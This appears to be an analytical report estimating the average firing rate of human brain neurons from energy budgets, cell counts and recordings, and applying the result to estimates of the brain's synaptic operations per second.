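The brain as a whole does not increase its energy use in the same way. Lennie argued that regions must therefore share a nearly fixed supply, and that this explains why the brain controls blood flow so locally. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) uses these local changes in blood flow to map brain activity. Lennie also suggested that selective attention may partly be a way to direct energy to the neurons a task requires.

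Later evidence supports the fixed supply. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, concluded that demanding mental tasks raise the brain's energy use by only about 5%. The number of spikes could still rise by much more. In Lennie's budget, spikes use only 13% of the cortex's energy, so a 5% increase in cortical energy, used entirely for spikes, would power about 40% more of them. If spikes used 80% of the energy, the same increase would power only about 6% more.

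## Do later energy budgets and measurements support so low a rate?

Most later work points to a higher average rate in the human cortex than Lennie's 0.16 Hz, perhaps about 1 Hz. Spikes use less energy than he assumed, but correcting for that raises his estimate only to about 0.22 Hz. The larger disagreement is over how much of the cortex's energy goes to spikes. Lennie put the share at 13%, while several groups that measured the brain's chemistry in living people and animals put it at 70% or more.

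### What a spike costs after the revisions

Lennie's figures include the fourfold allowance, derived from the squid, for overlapping sodium and potassium currents. An axon 100 millimetres long and 0.3 micrometres thick has about 9.4 × 10^−4 square centimetres of membrane. At 1 microfarad per square centimetre, a spike of 100 millivolts needs at least 9.4 × 10^−11 coulombs of sodium. Lennie used 3.8 × 10^−10 coulombs, four times as much.

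*Energy-efficient action potentials in hippocampal mossy fibers* (2009) reports a much smaller overlap in rats. These fibres are thin, unmyelinated axons, distinct from the cerebellar fibres of the same name. Their sodium current died away quickly and their potassium current started late, so total sodium entry was only 1.3 times the minimum. Carter and Bean had found a similar ratio, 1.24, at the cell bodies of cortical pyramidal cells.

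Lennie calculated that it takes 920 million ATP to restore the ions that move as a spike spreads through the axon, dendrites and cell body. Replacing the factor of 4 with 1.3 cuts this by two thirds, to about 300 million (920 × 1.3/4). The other energy uses stay the same, so the total per spike falls by about a quarter, from 2.4 to 1.8 billion ATP. In Lennie's calculation, that raises the sustainable rate from 0.16 to 0.22 Hz.

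The saving may be smaller in some cells. In computer models, Sengupta and colleagues raised a spike's energy use more than tenfold just by changing the overlap, so a ratio from one type of axon may not apply to another. In the earlier study that Hu and colleagues used for comparison, the values for layer 5 axons were close to 2. If the right factor for human cortical axons is 2, the whole spike uses only a fifth less energy than Lennie thought.

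Another correction lowers the sustainable rate again. Lennie's 50% failure rate at synapses may be too high, since he noted that experiments near body temperature had found rates below 20% when spikes were infrequent. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* suggests that the early budgets assumed too little release, and *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex*, a 2026 review, describes a high probability of release in human cortex. If 80% of synapses release transmitter, a spike uses about 2.6 billion ATP even with the lower estimate for the axon, and the sustainable rate falls back to about 0.15 Hz. Reliable release increases the energy used by each spike, but the review treats it as a way to save energy, presumably because fewer spikes then fail to pass on a signal.

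Inhibitory spikes probably use much less energy than excitatory ones. Over half of the energy in Lennie's budget goes to pumping out sodium that glutamate lets into the receiving neurons. Inhibitory synapses mostly let chloride through instead, and restoring the chloride gradient takes less than 1% of the energy needed for an equivalent change in sodium, according to an estimate that Howarth and colleagues cite. The 2025 review *Challenges of Investigating Compartmentalized Brain Energy Metabolism* also describes inhibitory transmission as less energy-demanding overall.

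This helps reconcile Lennie's estimate with the firing rates of interneurons. His budget gives the pump about 0.34 billion ATP a second per cortical neuron to restore ion gradients after spikes. With the sodium ratio of 1.6 that Hu and colleagues found in fast-spiking axons, and an axon of average size, an inhibitory spike would need about 0.37 billion ATP. If interneurons are a fifth of cortical neurons and fire at 2 Hz, they would use 0.15 billion of the 0.34 billion. The remaining 0.19 billion would let excitatory cells fire at about 0.15 Hz, giving an average of about 0.5 Hz over all neurons. Lennie's energy supply can therefore support an overall average much higher than 0.16 Hz, but only if pyramidal cells fire as rarely as he thought.

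### Which budgets assume the firing rate

Howarth and colleagues recalculated Attwell and Laughlin's budget for the rat cortex with the lower sodium ratio. They assumed an average rate of 4 Hz and treated all neurons as excitatory, because about 90% of cells and synapses are. They estimated that signalling uses 20.4 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, 32% less than in the original budget. The effects of glutamate on receiving neurons account for 50% of this, spikes themselves for 21%, resting potentials for 20%, and the release and recycling of transmitter for the remaining 9%.

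Their total agrees only loosely with the measured energy use of 33 to 50 micromoles. Including housekeeping, it would be 27 micromoles if housekeeping takes a quarter of all energy, or 41 if it takes half. The same budget can be used to estimate the firing rate from the measured energy use. Resting potentials use about 4.1 micromoles at any rate, and everything else in the budget uses about 4.1 more per hertz. The rat cortex could therefore sustain anything from 3 to 8 Hz, depending on which measured total and which housekeeping share is right. This makes the agreement weak evidence for 4 Hz in particular, and it concerns rats.

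Three later budgets included human tissue. Hyder and colleagues (2013) used firing rates recorded in rats, in states ranging from electrical silence to sensory stimulation. They found that fixed energy values for signalling and for everything else could predict glucose use in every state. They then applied these values to people, using electrical recordings from the scalp to estimate activity. Yu and colleagues (2018) calculated energy use from the anatomy of human and rat neurons and compared the results with chemical measurements in living brains. Levy and Calvert (2021) wanted to separate the energy the human cortex uses for computation within neurons from the energy it uses for communication between them.

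| Budget | Tissue | Average firing rate | Source of the rate | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howarth and colleagues | Rat cortex | 4 Hz | Assumed | Signalling uses 20.4 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute |
| Hyder and colleagues | Rat and human cortex | Varied with state | Recordings in rats, scalp signals in people | Non-signalling processes use about 20% of waking energy |
| Yu and colleagues | Rat and human brain | About 1.2 Hz in human cortex | Inferred from chemical measurements | Signalling uses about 70% of energy in waking cortex |
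| Levy and Calvert | Human cortex | About 1 Hz | Assumed | Computation uses 0.1 watts, communication 3.5 watts |

An energy budget that takes a firing rate as an input cannot confirm that rate. Howarth and colleagues and Levy and Calvert therefore provide no evidence for the average, and neither, for the most part, do Hyder and colleagues, who started from recorded activity. Yu and colleagues' 1.2 Hz is the only rate in the table that came out of the calculation. It is about a quarter of their rate for rats. It is probably also the basis of the 1.15 Hz for humans mentioned earlier, which should not count as separate support. The estimate depends on the calculated energy use of each spike. It also describes glutamate signalling, so it provides little information about inhibitory cells.

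### How much of the energy depends on spikes

The chemical measurements come from magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which can follow labelled atoms through the living brain. Researchers infuse glucose that contains carbon-13, a harmless heavier form of carbon. As cells burn the glucose, some of the carbon passes into the transmitter glutamate and then into glutamine, which astrocytes make from used glutamate and return to neurons. The speed at which the label appears in each shows how fast neurons burn glucose and cycle glutamate.

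Comparing the two speeds at different levels of activity gives an estimate of the energy that neurons would use without transmitter cycling. *Modeling the glutamate–glutamine neurotransmitter cycle* reports that results from several laboratories, in rats and humans, agree well on the relationship between the two speeds. By these results, neuronal activity accounts for about 80% of resting energy use in the awake brain.

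If these shares apply to spikes, Lennie's figure of 3.0 billion ATP molecules per neuron per second gives the average firing rates below. They are calculated from three estimates of the energy used per spike, which are the revised estimate, Lennie's original, and the revised estimate adjusted for more reliable synapses.

| Share of cortical energy tied to spikes | 1.8 billion ATP per spike | 2.4 billion | 2.6 billion |
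|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 0.22 Hz | 0.16 Hz | 0.15 Hz |
| 45% | 0.75 Hz | 0.56 Hz | 0.52 Hz |
| 70% | 1.16 Hz | 0.87 Hz | 0.80 Hz |
| 80% | 1.33 Hz | 0.99 Hz | 0.92 Hz |

The estimated firing rate depends far more on the share of energy spent on spiking than on the energy per spike. Raising the share from 13% to 70% increases the rate more than fivefold, while the full range of values for energy per spike changes it by less than half.

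The two ways of dividing up the energy cannot both be right. Lennie calculated that resting potentials in neurons and astrocytes take 38% of the cortex's energy. If spikes take 70%, only 30% is left for resting potentials and housekeeping together. Lennie's 38% could be too high, although he thought it more likely to be too low.

The spectroscopy has weaknesses too. One group argued that the signal is too noisy to give a precise cycling rate, although later work from several laboratories disputed this. Synapses also release some transmitter spontaneously, so a link between energy use and glutamate cycling does not prove that spikes cause all of the cycling. If resting energy use rises and falls with activity, for example because a drug changes how much sodium leaks into cells, the comparison would count those changes as signalling.

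Housekeeping may also use more energy than the spectroscopy implies. Engl and colleagues blocked housekeeping processes one at a time in slices of juvenile rat brain and measured the drop in oxygen use. Rebuilding two parts of the cells' internal skeleton accounted for 25% and 22% of oxygen use, and making fats for another 18%. These shares are probably too high for an awake adult, because slices lack much of the normal activity and a juvenile brain is still growing. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with housekeeping using only 20% of the adult total, unless signalling uses far more energy in the living brain than in slices.

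Larios, Sullere and Gu (2025), in *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, write that 70% to 80% of the brain's energy goes to maintaining resting potentials and recycling vesicles. That figure includes energy that silent neurons use, so it can't be used as the share for spikes in the table above.

Anaesthesia offers a separate check on Lennie's estimate. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, cites a fall of about 45% in the brain's glucose or oxygen use when an anaesthetic makes a person unconscious. If spikes used only 13% of the energy, silencing every neuron would save only 13%. Taken at face value, the fall means that at least 45% of waking energy depends on spikes, enough for 0.5 to 0.75 Hz in the cortex. Anaesthetics could also save energy in other ways, but those would have to account for most of the drop for Lennie's estimate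 to hold.

Stimulating the cortex raises its energy use less than Lennie believed. His estimate for the visual cortex treated a 50% rise in glucose use as an equal rise in ATP. But as Larios and colleagues explain, oxygen use does not rise in proportion to glucose use when neurons suddenly become more active, and cells get only two ATP from each glucose molecule they break down without using oxygen. *Synapses* cites a 13% to 17% increase in ATP production in the human visual cortex, from 11.1 to between 12.5 and 13.0 micromoles per gram per minute.

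If each cubic millimetre holds 40,000 neurons and each spike uses 1.8 billion ATP molecules, this increase would fuel only 0.2 to 0.3 more spikes per neuron per second, compared with Lennie's 0.80. That would at least double the neurons' firing rate if they averaged 0.2 Hz beforehand, but raise it by only about a quarter if they averaged 1 Hz.

### Energy per neuron in larger brains

Herculano-Houzel's main finding was about how the energy supply varies between species. She calculated glucose use per neuron by multiplying published rates of glucose use in awake animals by brain mass and dividing by the number of neurons, which her group had counted with the same method as Azevedo and colleagues.

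| Species | Brain mass (g) | Neurons | Glucose per gram per minute (micromoles) | Glucose per neuron per minute (10^−9 micromoles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.42 | 71 million | 0.89 | 5.20 |
| Rat | 1.8 | 200 million | 0.68 | 6.10 |
| Squirrel | 5.5 | 472 million | 0.60 | 7.05 |
| Macaque | 87 | 6.4 billion | 0.36 | 4.93 |
| Baboon | 149 | 10.9 billion | 0.44 | 6.00 |
| Human | 1,509 | 86 billion | 0.31 | 5.44 |

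Brain mass varied 3,600-fold, but glucose use per neuron varied only 1.4-fold and showed no trend with brain size. Jan Karbowski had earlier concluded that energy use per neuron increases in larger brains. Herculano-Houzel rejected that conclusion because Karbowski had assumed that neuron density falls with brain size in the same way in all mammals, whereas her counts showed that this relationship differs between rodents and primates.

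The near-constant figure applies best to the whole brain. In the cortex alone, the average was 15 × 10^−9 micromoles of glucose a minute, with a standard deviation of about a third of that. At Lennie's 30 ATP per glucose, the average is 4.5 billion ATP a second, 50% more than his figure for humans. Six species are also too few to rule out a modest trend.

If the supply per neuron is fixed, Herculano-Houzel argued, brains with larger neurons must have ways to limit firing and synaptic activity.

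*Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* reports that the rat neuron in Howarth and colleagues' budget uses 2.22 billion ATP a second for signalling when firing at 4 Hz. Its resting potential uses 0.44 billion of this, and each spike uses another 0.44 billion, including its effects on other cells. By Lennie's scaling, a human neuron's resting potential uses 2.6 times as much, or 1.15 billion. If the human neuron has the same total, 1.07 billion is left for spikes. At 1.8 billion per spike, that is enough for roughly 0.6 spikes a second.

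This result depends on the assumption that rat neurons average 4 Hz. If they average only 1.5 Hz, the same budget comes to 1.1 billion ATP a second, and maintaining the resting potential in human neurons would use all of it. Since human neurons do fire, either rat neurons average more than 1.5 Hz or the scaled-up estimate of resting energy use is too high. The species comparison therefore supports a lower rate in humans than in rats but doesn't determine what that rate is.

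*Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons* reports that mitochondria, which make most of a cell's ATP, are about equally dense in the cortex of large-brained and small-brained mammals, so large brains have more of them per neuron. That suggests human neurons can make more ATP, but glucose use per gram in humans is only about a third of that in mice, so human mitochondria probably make ATP more slowly.

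### The limit on granule cells

Energy also limits the firing rates of cerebellar granule cells, but only loosely. Across the same six species, a neuron in the cerebellum used on average about a seventeenth as much glucose as one in the cortex, but each of its spikes also takes much less energy.

In 2010, Howarth and others published an energy budget for the rat cerebellum that counted each type of cell separately. The 2012 update lowered the total for signalling from 16.5 to 12.8 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, mainly because granule cell spikes appeared to need only 1.04 times the minimum amount of sodium. That ratio comes from a computer model adapted from turtle cells, so Howarth and colleagues also tried a ratio of 1.6, which raised the total by just 4%.

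Each Purkinje cell uses 62 times as much energy as a granule cell, but rats have 274 granule cells for every Purkinje cell. Granule cells therefore use 67% of the signalling energy and Purkinje cells 15%. By the counts given earlier, humans have about 2,300 to 4,600 granule cells per Purkinje cell, so the Purkinje cells' share is probably smaller in humans.

A rat granule cell, whose axon is about 4.5 millimetres long, uses 71% of its signalling energy to maintain resting potentials rather than to fire. Howarth and colleagues assumed that granule cells average 3 Hz, because they knew of no good measurement. Doubling the rate to 6 Hz raised the cerebellum's signalling energy by 17%, or about 0.7 micromoles for each extra hertz. (They also describe this as a 1.1% increase per hertz, but 0.7 is 5.5% of 12.8.) By this calculation, a granule cell spike uses about 11 million ATP, including its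 effects on other cells, which is a fortieth of what a spike uses in the rat cortex.

The measured energy use of the cerebellum in awake rats is 20.5 micromoles per gram per minute. The rate that fits this total depends on how much goes to housekeeping:

| Housekeeping share | Left for signalling (micromoles) | Granule cell rate that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.4 | 6.5 Hz |
| 38% | 12.8 | 3 Hz |
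| 45% | 11.3 | 0.9 Hz |
| 50% | 10.3 | None: silent granule cells already need 10.6 |

Published estimates of the housekeeping share range from 25% to 50%, so the budget rules out an average much above 6.5 Hz in rats but allows any lower rate. The resting rates of 0.1 to 1 Hz from patch recordings in mice would fit the budget if housekeeping takes a little under half of the energy.

Two other assumptions could change this limit. Howarth and colleagues assumed that 85% of the synapses between parallel fibres and Purkinje cells are silent, meaning they release no transmitter. If all of them were active, signalling would need 17.6 micromoles at 3 Hz, and the limit would drop below 3 Hz unless housekeeping took less than 15% of the energy. The axon's resting energy use matters even more. When Howarth and colleagues gave the axon's membrane the same resting properties as the cell body's, the total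 rose to 44.9 micromoles, more than twice the measured energy use, so they rejected that assumption. A smaller error in the axon's resting energy use could still change the limit by several hertz.

For humans, the limit is probably lower. Herculano-Houzel's average for the cerebellum is equivalent to about 260 million ATP a second per neuron. Subtracting a quarter for housekeeping leaves about 200 million, almost exactly the rat budget's figure per granule cell at 3 Hz, which includes the energy that other cerebellar cells use. If human granule cells use as much energy as those of rats at the same firing rate, they could average about 3 Hz at most, and longer axons would lower the limit further.

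## What is the average firing rate of the whole human brain?

Neurons in the human brain probably average about 0.2 to 2 spikes a second over a whole day, and a figure a little below 1 Hz fits the evidence best. No one has measured this average directly. Two published estimates, built from data on separate parts of the brain, differ more than sixtyfold. AI Impacts calculated 0.29 Hz and settled on a range of 0.1 to 2 Hz, while Martins and colleagues calculated a total number of synaptic events that implies about 18 Hz.

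### Scaling up from the cortex

AI Impacts started from Lennie's 0.16 Hz for the neocortex. It reasoned that a spike uses energy in proportion to the area of membrane it crosses, and that this area is roughly proportional to volume. A region's energy use should then be proportional to its volume times its firing rate, so

cortex's share of energy = cortex's share of volume × (cortical rate ÷ whole-brain rate)

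If the cortex has an average firing rate of 0.16 Hz, uses 44% of the brain's energy and makes up 80% of its volume, the whole-brain rate is 0.8 × 0.16/0.44 = 0.29 Hz. A cortical rate of 1 Hz, which AI Impacts treats as a high value, gives a whole-brain rate of 1.8 Hz.

The two percentages describe cortices of different sizes. Lennie got the 44% by calculating that 475 grams of cortex use 34 of the 77 milligrams of glucose that the whole brain uses each minute. A cortex of that size is about 37% of the brain. The 80% comes from a 1981 study by Heinz Stephan and colleagues, in which the neocortex takes up 1,006 of the brain's 1,252 cubic centimetres. Stephan's figure probably includes the white matter under the cortex, because Azevedo and colleagues found that the cortex and its white matter together make up 82% of the brain's mass.

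Using Lennie's 37% lowers the estimate to 0.37 × 0.16/0.44 = 0.13 Hz, and the high value to 0.84 Hz. Using Stephan's larger cortex for both percentages gives nearly the same estimate. At Lennie's rate of glucose use per gram, that cortex would use 73 milligrams of glucose a minute, or 94% of the brain's supply, which gives 0.8 × 0.16/0.94 = 0.14 Hz. The whole-brain rate exceeds the cortical rate only if the calculation mixes the two cortex sizes.

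Even with matching percentages, the formula is unreliable because it treats all energy as if it went to spikes. In Lennie's energy budget only 13% does, so a tenfold rise in the cortical firing rate would roughly double the cortex's energy use. The corrected percentages imply that the whole brain uses about 16% less energy per gram than the cortex, so the formula gives a firing rate 16% lower. But if all brain tissue had the same fixed energy use per gram as the cortex in Lennie's budget, a region using 16% less energy would have none left for spikes.

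The formula also weights each region by its volume, whereas a per-neuron average weights it by its number of neurons. If every cerebellar neuron fired 1 Hz faster, the volume-weighted average would rise by about 0.1 Hz, but the per-neuron average would rise by 0.8 Hz.

AI Impacts' other evidence also comes from the cortex. It cites a 1997 study by Baddeley and colleagues that found average rates of 2 to 4 Hz in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats and 14 to 18 Hz in the temporal cortex of awake macaques. AI Impacts divided these rates and an older figure of 9 Hz for cats by ten to allow for silent neurons, which gave roughly 0.3 to 1.8 Hz. Some reduction is reasonable, since Baddeley and colleagues used only cells that responded to visual stimuli. But the factor of ten depends on the disputed claim that 90% of neurons are silent.

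AI Impacts describes both arguments as relatively weak. Its range of 0.1 to 2 Hz is wide enough to contain the true value, but neither argument is based on recordings from the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons.

### Adding up types of neuron

Martins and colleagues estimated how much data a network of nanorobots would have to handle if one at every synapse in a living brain recorded each arriving spike. They divided neurons into regular-spiking, bursting and fast-spiking cells. For each region, they multiplied the average firing rate of this mix of cells by the region's number of synapses. Adding up the regions gave a total of 4.3 × 10^15 synaptic events a second.

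The cortex accounts for 3.0 × 10^15 of these, or 70%. Spread over the 1.64 × 10^14 cortical synapses that the paper assumes, this is 18.5 events per synapse per second. The same number follows from the rates in one of the paper's notes, which are 7.5 Hz for regular-spiking cells (54% of the total), 30 Hz for bursting cells (43%) and 50 Hz for fast-spiking cells (3%):

0.54 × 7.5 + 0.43 × 30 + 0.03 × 50 = 18.5 Hz

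These rates are the midpoints of ranges that Martins and colleagues give for cells under "appropriate stimulation", so they do not describe ordinary waking activity. The paper also cites waking rates of 9.4, 15.0 and 23.7 Hz for the three types, which Steriade and colleagues measured in cats. Using those rates, the cortical average would be 12 Hz.

Bursting cells produce 70% of the spikes in this calculation, which assumes that they make up 43% of cells. Published estimates of their share range from 4% to 43%. If only 4% of cells were bursting and the rest were regular-spiking, the calculated average during waking would be 10 Hz.

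The cerebellum is a weaker part of the estimate. Martins and colleagues had no breakdown of cerebellar cells by firing pattern, so they used the percentages from the neocortex. This gives cerebellar neurons an average rate of nearly 19 Hz, about 150 times the rate Powell and colleagues measured in the granule cells of resting mice.

This mistake has little effect on the number of synaptic events, because the paper gives the cerebellum only a fifth as many synapses as the cortex. Even if the cerebellum were silent, the total would fall by 15%. The per-neuron average changes much more. If cerebellar neurons fired at 0.1 Hz and all other neurons still fired at 18.5 Hz, the average would be 3.7 Hz, based on Azevedo and colleagues' cell counts.

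The paper also overestimates the number of neurons in the rest of the brain. For many of the smaller regions, including most of the brainstem, Martins and colleagues multiplied the region's volume by the density of neurons in the neocortex. Their estimates for the regions outside the cortex and cerebellum add up to 4.2 billion neurons, six times the 0.69 billion that Azevedo and colleagues counted.

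The cortex's energy supply is far too small to sustain an average firing rate of 18.5 Hz. Lennie calculated that 1.8 Hz would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that 13 Hz would take more than the whole body uses. Even with the revised estimate of 1.8 billion ATP molecules per spike, 18.5 Hz would need about 11 times the cortex's energy supply.

The cortical figure is about 115 times Lennie's 0.16 Hz. A factor of 1.8 comes from using stimulated rates and the highest share of bursting cells. Without those choices, the figure is 10 Hz, still about 7 times the 1.4 Hz implied by Chung and colleagues' human recordings, probably because of species differences and electrodes that favour active cells. The remaining factor of 9, between the human recordings and Lennie's energy budget, is the only part of the gap on which the evidence is still seriously divided.

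Martins and colleagues had reason to choose high rates, since they describe the total as the maximum their network would have to detect. But *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, a later review of possible links between brains and computers, repeats the paper's related figure of 5.52 × 10^16 bits a second as an estimate of the information in the brain's spikes, without mentioning that the figure assumes the cells are stimulated.

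### Counting spikes by class of neuron

A more direct way to calculate the per-neuron average is to weight each class's firing rate by its number of neurons. The table below combines cell counts from Azevedo and colleagues with low firing rates, including Lennie's 0.16 Hz for the cortex. It treats all 69 billion cerebellar neurons as granule cells, since almost all of them are, and adds the Purkinje cells separately.

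| Class | Neurons | Rate | Spikes per second | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 16.3 billion | 0.16 Hz | 2.6 billion | 0.03 Hz |
| Granule cells | 69.0 billion | 0.1 Hz | 6.9 billion | 0.08 Hz |
| Purkinje cells | 15 million | 60 Hz | 0.9 billion | 0.01 Hz |
| Rest of the brain | 0.69 billion | 10 Hz | 6.9 billion | 0.08 Hz |
| Whole brain | 86 billion | – | 17.3 billion | 0.20 Hz |

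The "rest of the brain" produces as many spikes as the granule cells, with a hundredth as many neurons. Its 10 Hz average is fairly high. Martins and colleagues count 415 million neurons in the basal ganglia, most of them presumably the slow-firing projection neurons of the striatum. If those 415 million average 0.5 Hz, the other 275 million neurons in the group must average 24 Hz to bring the overall average to 10 Hz. That rate is possible for some brainstem and pallidal cells but high for such a large and mixed population.

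Purkinje cells have very little influence on the brain's average firing rate, although published counts of them differ almost twofold. *On the number of Purkinje cells in the human cerebellum* (1989) reports an average of 15.4 million in 12 brains, most of them known to be from elderly people. BioNumbers lists 28.6 million from a 2003 study of 19 men aged 19 to 84. *A novel approach to non biased systematic random sampling* reports 19.7 to 27.0 million in four men. If there are 15.4 million Purkinje cells, each would have to fire about 560 Hz faster to raise the brain's average by 0.1 Hz.

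The inhibitory interneurons of the cerebellum probably contribute more spikes than the Purkinje cells. *Beyond synaptic plasticity* models the cerebellum with 16 stellate cells, 6 basket cells and 1 Golgi cell for every Purkinje cell, or 23 interneurons in total. With 15 million Purkinje cells, that would be about 345 million interneurons. If they fired at the 20 Hz that Jelitai and colleagues found in resting mice, they would produce 6.9 billion spikes a second, almost eight times the Purkinje cells' output. The ratios may not hold in humans, who have several times as many granule cells per Purkinje cell as the model assumes.

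Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to the low case | Whole-brain average |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 Hz |
| Rest of the brain at 2 Hz | 0.14 Hz |
| 28.6 million Purkinje cells at 105 Hz | 0.23 Hz |
| 345 million cerebellar interneurons at 20 Hz added | 0.28 Hz |
| Cortex at 1 Hz | 0.36 Hz |
| Granule cells at 0.4 Hz | 0.44 Hz |
| Granule cells at 1 Hz | 0.92 Hz |
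| Granule cells at 5 Hz | 4.1 Hz |

Raising the assumed cortical rate from 0.16 to 1 Hz, a range that covers most of the dispute over energy budgets, adds only 0.16 Hz to the whole-brain average. Raising the assumed granule cell rate from 0.1 to 1 Hz adds 0.72 Hz.

### Could granule cells average 5 Hz?

A granule cell rate of 5 Hz has experimental support, since Powell and colleagues found an average of 5.3 Hz in mice during locomotion. If every granule cell fired at 5.3 Hz all the time, the brain's average would exceed 4 Hz regardless of the firing rate in the cortex.

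The energy supply is only weak evidence against this. In Howarth and colleagues' energy budget for rats, a rate of 5 Hz would leave 31% of the cerebellum's energy for housekeeping, which is within the published range.

The energy supply is tighter in humans. If human granule cells use as much energy as those of rats at the same firing rate, firing at 5 Hz would leave only about 16% of Herculano-Houzel's average energy use per cerebellar neuron for housekeeping, which is less than the published estimates of what housekeeping requires. But that average has a standard deviation of about 40% across species, so this result doesn't firmly rule out 5 Hz.

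The energy use of the whole brain is an even weaker test. At the rat figure of about 11 million ATP per spike, raising all human granule cells from 0.1 to 5 Hz would increase the average firing rate per neuron twentyfold but the brain's energy use by only about 3%. *The restless brain* reports that changes in brain activity often alter energy use by less than 5%, so an increase of this size would not stand out. Longer axons in humans would increase the energy used by each granule cell spike, but a cortical spike would still probably use many times as much.

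For the same reason, Lennie's argument that only a small part of the cortex can be strongly active at once does not apply directly to the cerebellum. His limit depends on the energy each cortical spike uses, which by the figures above is about 160 times the energy of a granule cell spike.

Recordings from behaving animals are better evidence against a constant 5 Hz. Powell and colleagues measured their higher rate in only seven cells in a limb area, recording each for 17 to 65 seconds of movement. Most of the granule cells that Chen and colleagues recorded did not fire faster during whisking.

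The activity also falls when movement stops. In nine of Powell and colleagues' granule cells, the number of input currents rose from 100 to 145 a second as the mice started walking and fell from 139 to 106 a second after they stopped. The cells' output should fall more steeply than their input, because granule cells respond mainly to near-simultaneous inputs.

If the average granule cell fires at 0.12 Hz at rest and 5.3 Hz during movement, it would have to fire at its movement rate 94% of the time to average 5 Hz. With Jelitai and colleagues' higher movement rate of 10.2 Hz, it would still have to do so 48% of the time. People sleep for about a third of the day and sit still for much of the rest, and most movements do not involve the whole body, so an average of 5 Hz is very unlikely.

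More realistically, if half of the granule cells are in regions that respond strongly to movement and a person moves for a quarter of the day, Powell and colleagues' rates would give an average of about 0.8 Hz. An average near 1 Hz is also compatible with very sparse activity. If 1% of granule cells were firing bursts at 100 Hz at any moment and the others were silent, the average would be 1 Hz.

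### The range that fits the evidence

The next table combines values that seem reasonable for each class. The low value for the cortex is 0.5 Hz instead of 0.16 Hz, because interneurons alone would probably contribute about 0.4 Hz. The high value for granule cells is 2 Hz, which allows for frequent movement but stays below the rough human energy limit of 3 Hz. The number of Purkinje cells is 15.4, 22 or 28.6 million, and each has 23 interneurons.

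| Class | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 0.5 Hz | 1 Hz | 1.5 Hz |
| Granule cells | 0.1 Hz | 0.5 Hz | 2 Hz |
| Purkinje cells | 60 Hz | 80 Hz | 105 Hz |
| Cerebellar interneurons | 10 Hz | 20 Hz | 30 Hz |
| Rest of the brain | 2 Hz | 5 Hz | 20 Hz |
| Spikes per second, whole brain | 21 billion | 66 billion | 199 billion |
| Per-neuron average | 0.24 Hz | 0.77 Hz | 2.3 Hz |

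The low and high columns are unlikely extremes, because each requires every class to be near the same end of its range. The true average could still lie outside them if human granule cells behave very differently from those of mice. This range is close to AI Impacts' 0.1 to 2 Hz, but it comes from different evidence and depends mainly on the cerebellum.

Disagreements over the number of cortical neurons hardly change the result. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. In the middle case, the lowest count gives 0.75 Hz for the whole brain and the highest gives 0.78 Hz. The difference is small because extra neurons increase both the number of cells and the number of spikes.

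Granule cells account for about three quarters of the difference between the low and high columns, so the most useful measurement would be their average rate in several parts of the cerebellum over a full day of sleep, rest and movement. Researchers would need to choose the cells without regard to their activity, as they can with whole-cell recordings.

Recording from about 100 cells would reduce the standard error of the mean from 1.9 to 0.5 Hz, given the standard deviation of 5 Hz in individual rates during locomotion in Powell and colleagues' data. Keeping a pipette on such small cells through hours of natural behaviour would be harder, but researchers could combine short recordings from many animals with a separate record of how much of the day the animals spend in each state.

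## How does the spread of firing rates change estimates of the brain's operations per second?

Older estimates of the brain's computing power mostly assumed average firing rates of 5 to 200 Hz. Replacing those rates with 0.2 to 1 Hz lowers the estimates by a factor of 5 to 1,000. The differences between cell types affect the estimates less than their size suggests, because slow granule cells and fast Purkinje cells both produce only a small share of the brain's synaptic events. Cortical neurons produce most of them, so the rate to multiply by the number of synapses is close to the cortical average, probably a little below 1 Hz.

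### The rates that past estimates assumed

Carlsmith lists earlier estimates, as do Martins and colleagues. Most multiply a number of synapses by a firing rate and count each synaptic event as one operation. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle did this in 1989, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar in 1997 and 2010, the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1998, the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1999, the computer scientist Alan Dix in 2005 and the physicist Max Tegmark in 2017. The last two columns show their results recalculated at lower firing rates.

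| Estimate | Synapses | Assumed rate | Synaptic events per second | At 1 Hz | At 0.2 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil (1999) | 10^14 | 200 Hz | 2 × 10^16 | 10^14 | 2 × 10^13 |
| Bostrom (1998) | 5 × 10^14 | 100 Hz | 5 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^14 | 10^14 |
| Dix (2005) | 10^14 | 100 Hz | 10^16 | 10^14 | 2 × 10^13 |
| Merkle (1989) | 10^15 | 10 Hz | 10^16 | 10^15 | 2 × 10^14 |
| Sarpeshkar (1997) | 4.8 × 10^14 | 7.5 Hz | 3.6 × 10^15 | 4.8 × 10^14 | 10^14 |
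| Sarpeshkar (2010) | 2.4 × 10^14 | 5 Hz | 1.2 × 10^15 | 2.4 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Tegmark (2017) | 10^15 | 1 Hz | 10^15 | 10^15 | 2 × 10^14 |
| Carlsmith (2020) | 10^14 to 10^15 | 0.1 to 1 Hz | 10^13 to 10^15 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 2 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^14 |

The seven estimates made before 2020 originally differed fiftyfold, but at a common firing rate they differ only tenfold, entirely because they use different numbers of synapses. Writers handled that number loosely too. Sarpeshkar counted 240 trillion synapses in each of two cortices for the first of two estimates, and 240 trillion in total for the second. Bostrom also multiplied each event by five bits of information, bringing his published figure to about 10^17 operations a second.

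More recent work tends to use lower rates. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles*, assumed 0.7 Hz and calculated that the brain performs about 20 trillion synaptic operations a second for each watt it uses. That result requires about 500 trillion synapses, but the figure in the paper's text is 500 billion. A thousandfold error in the synapse count would change the estimate more than the disagreement over firing rates does.

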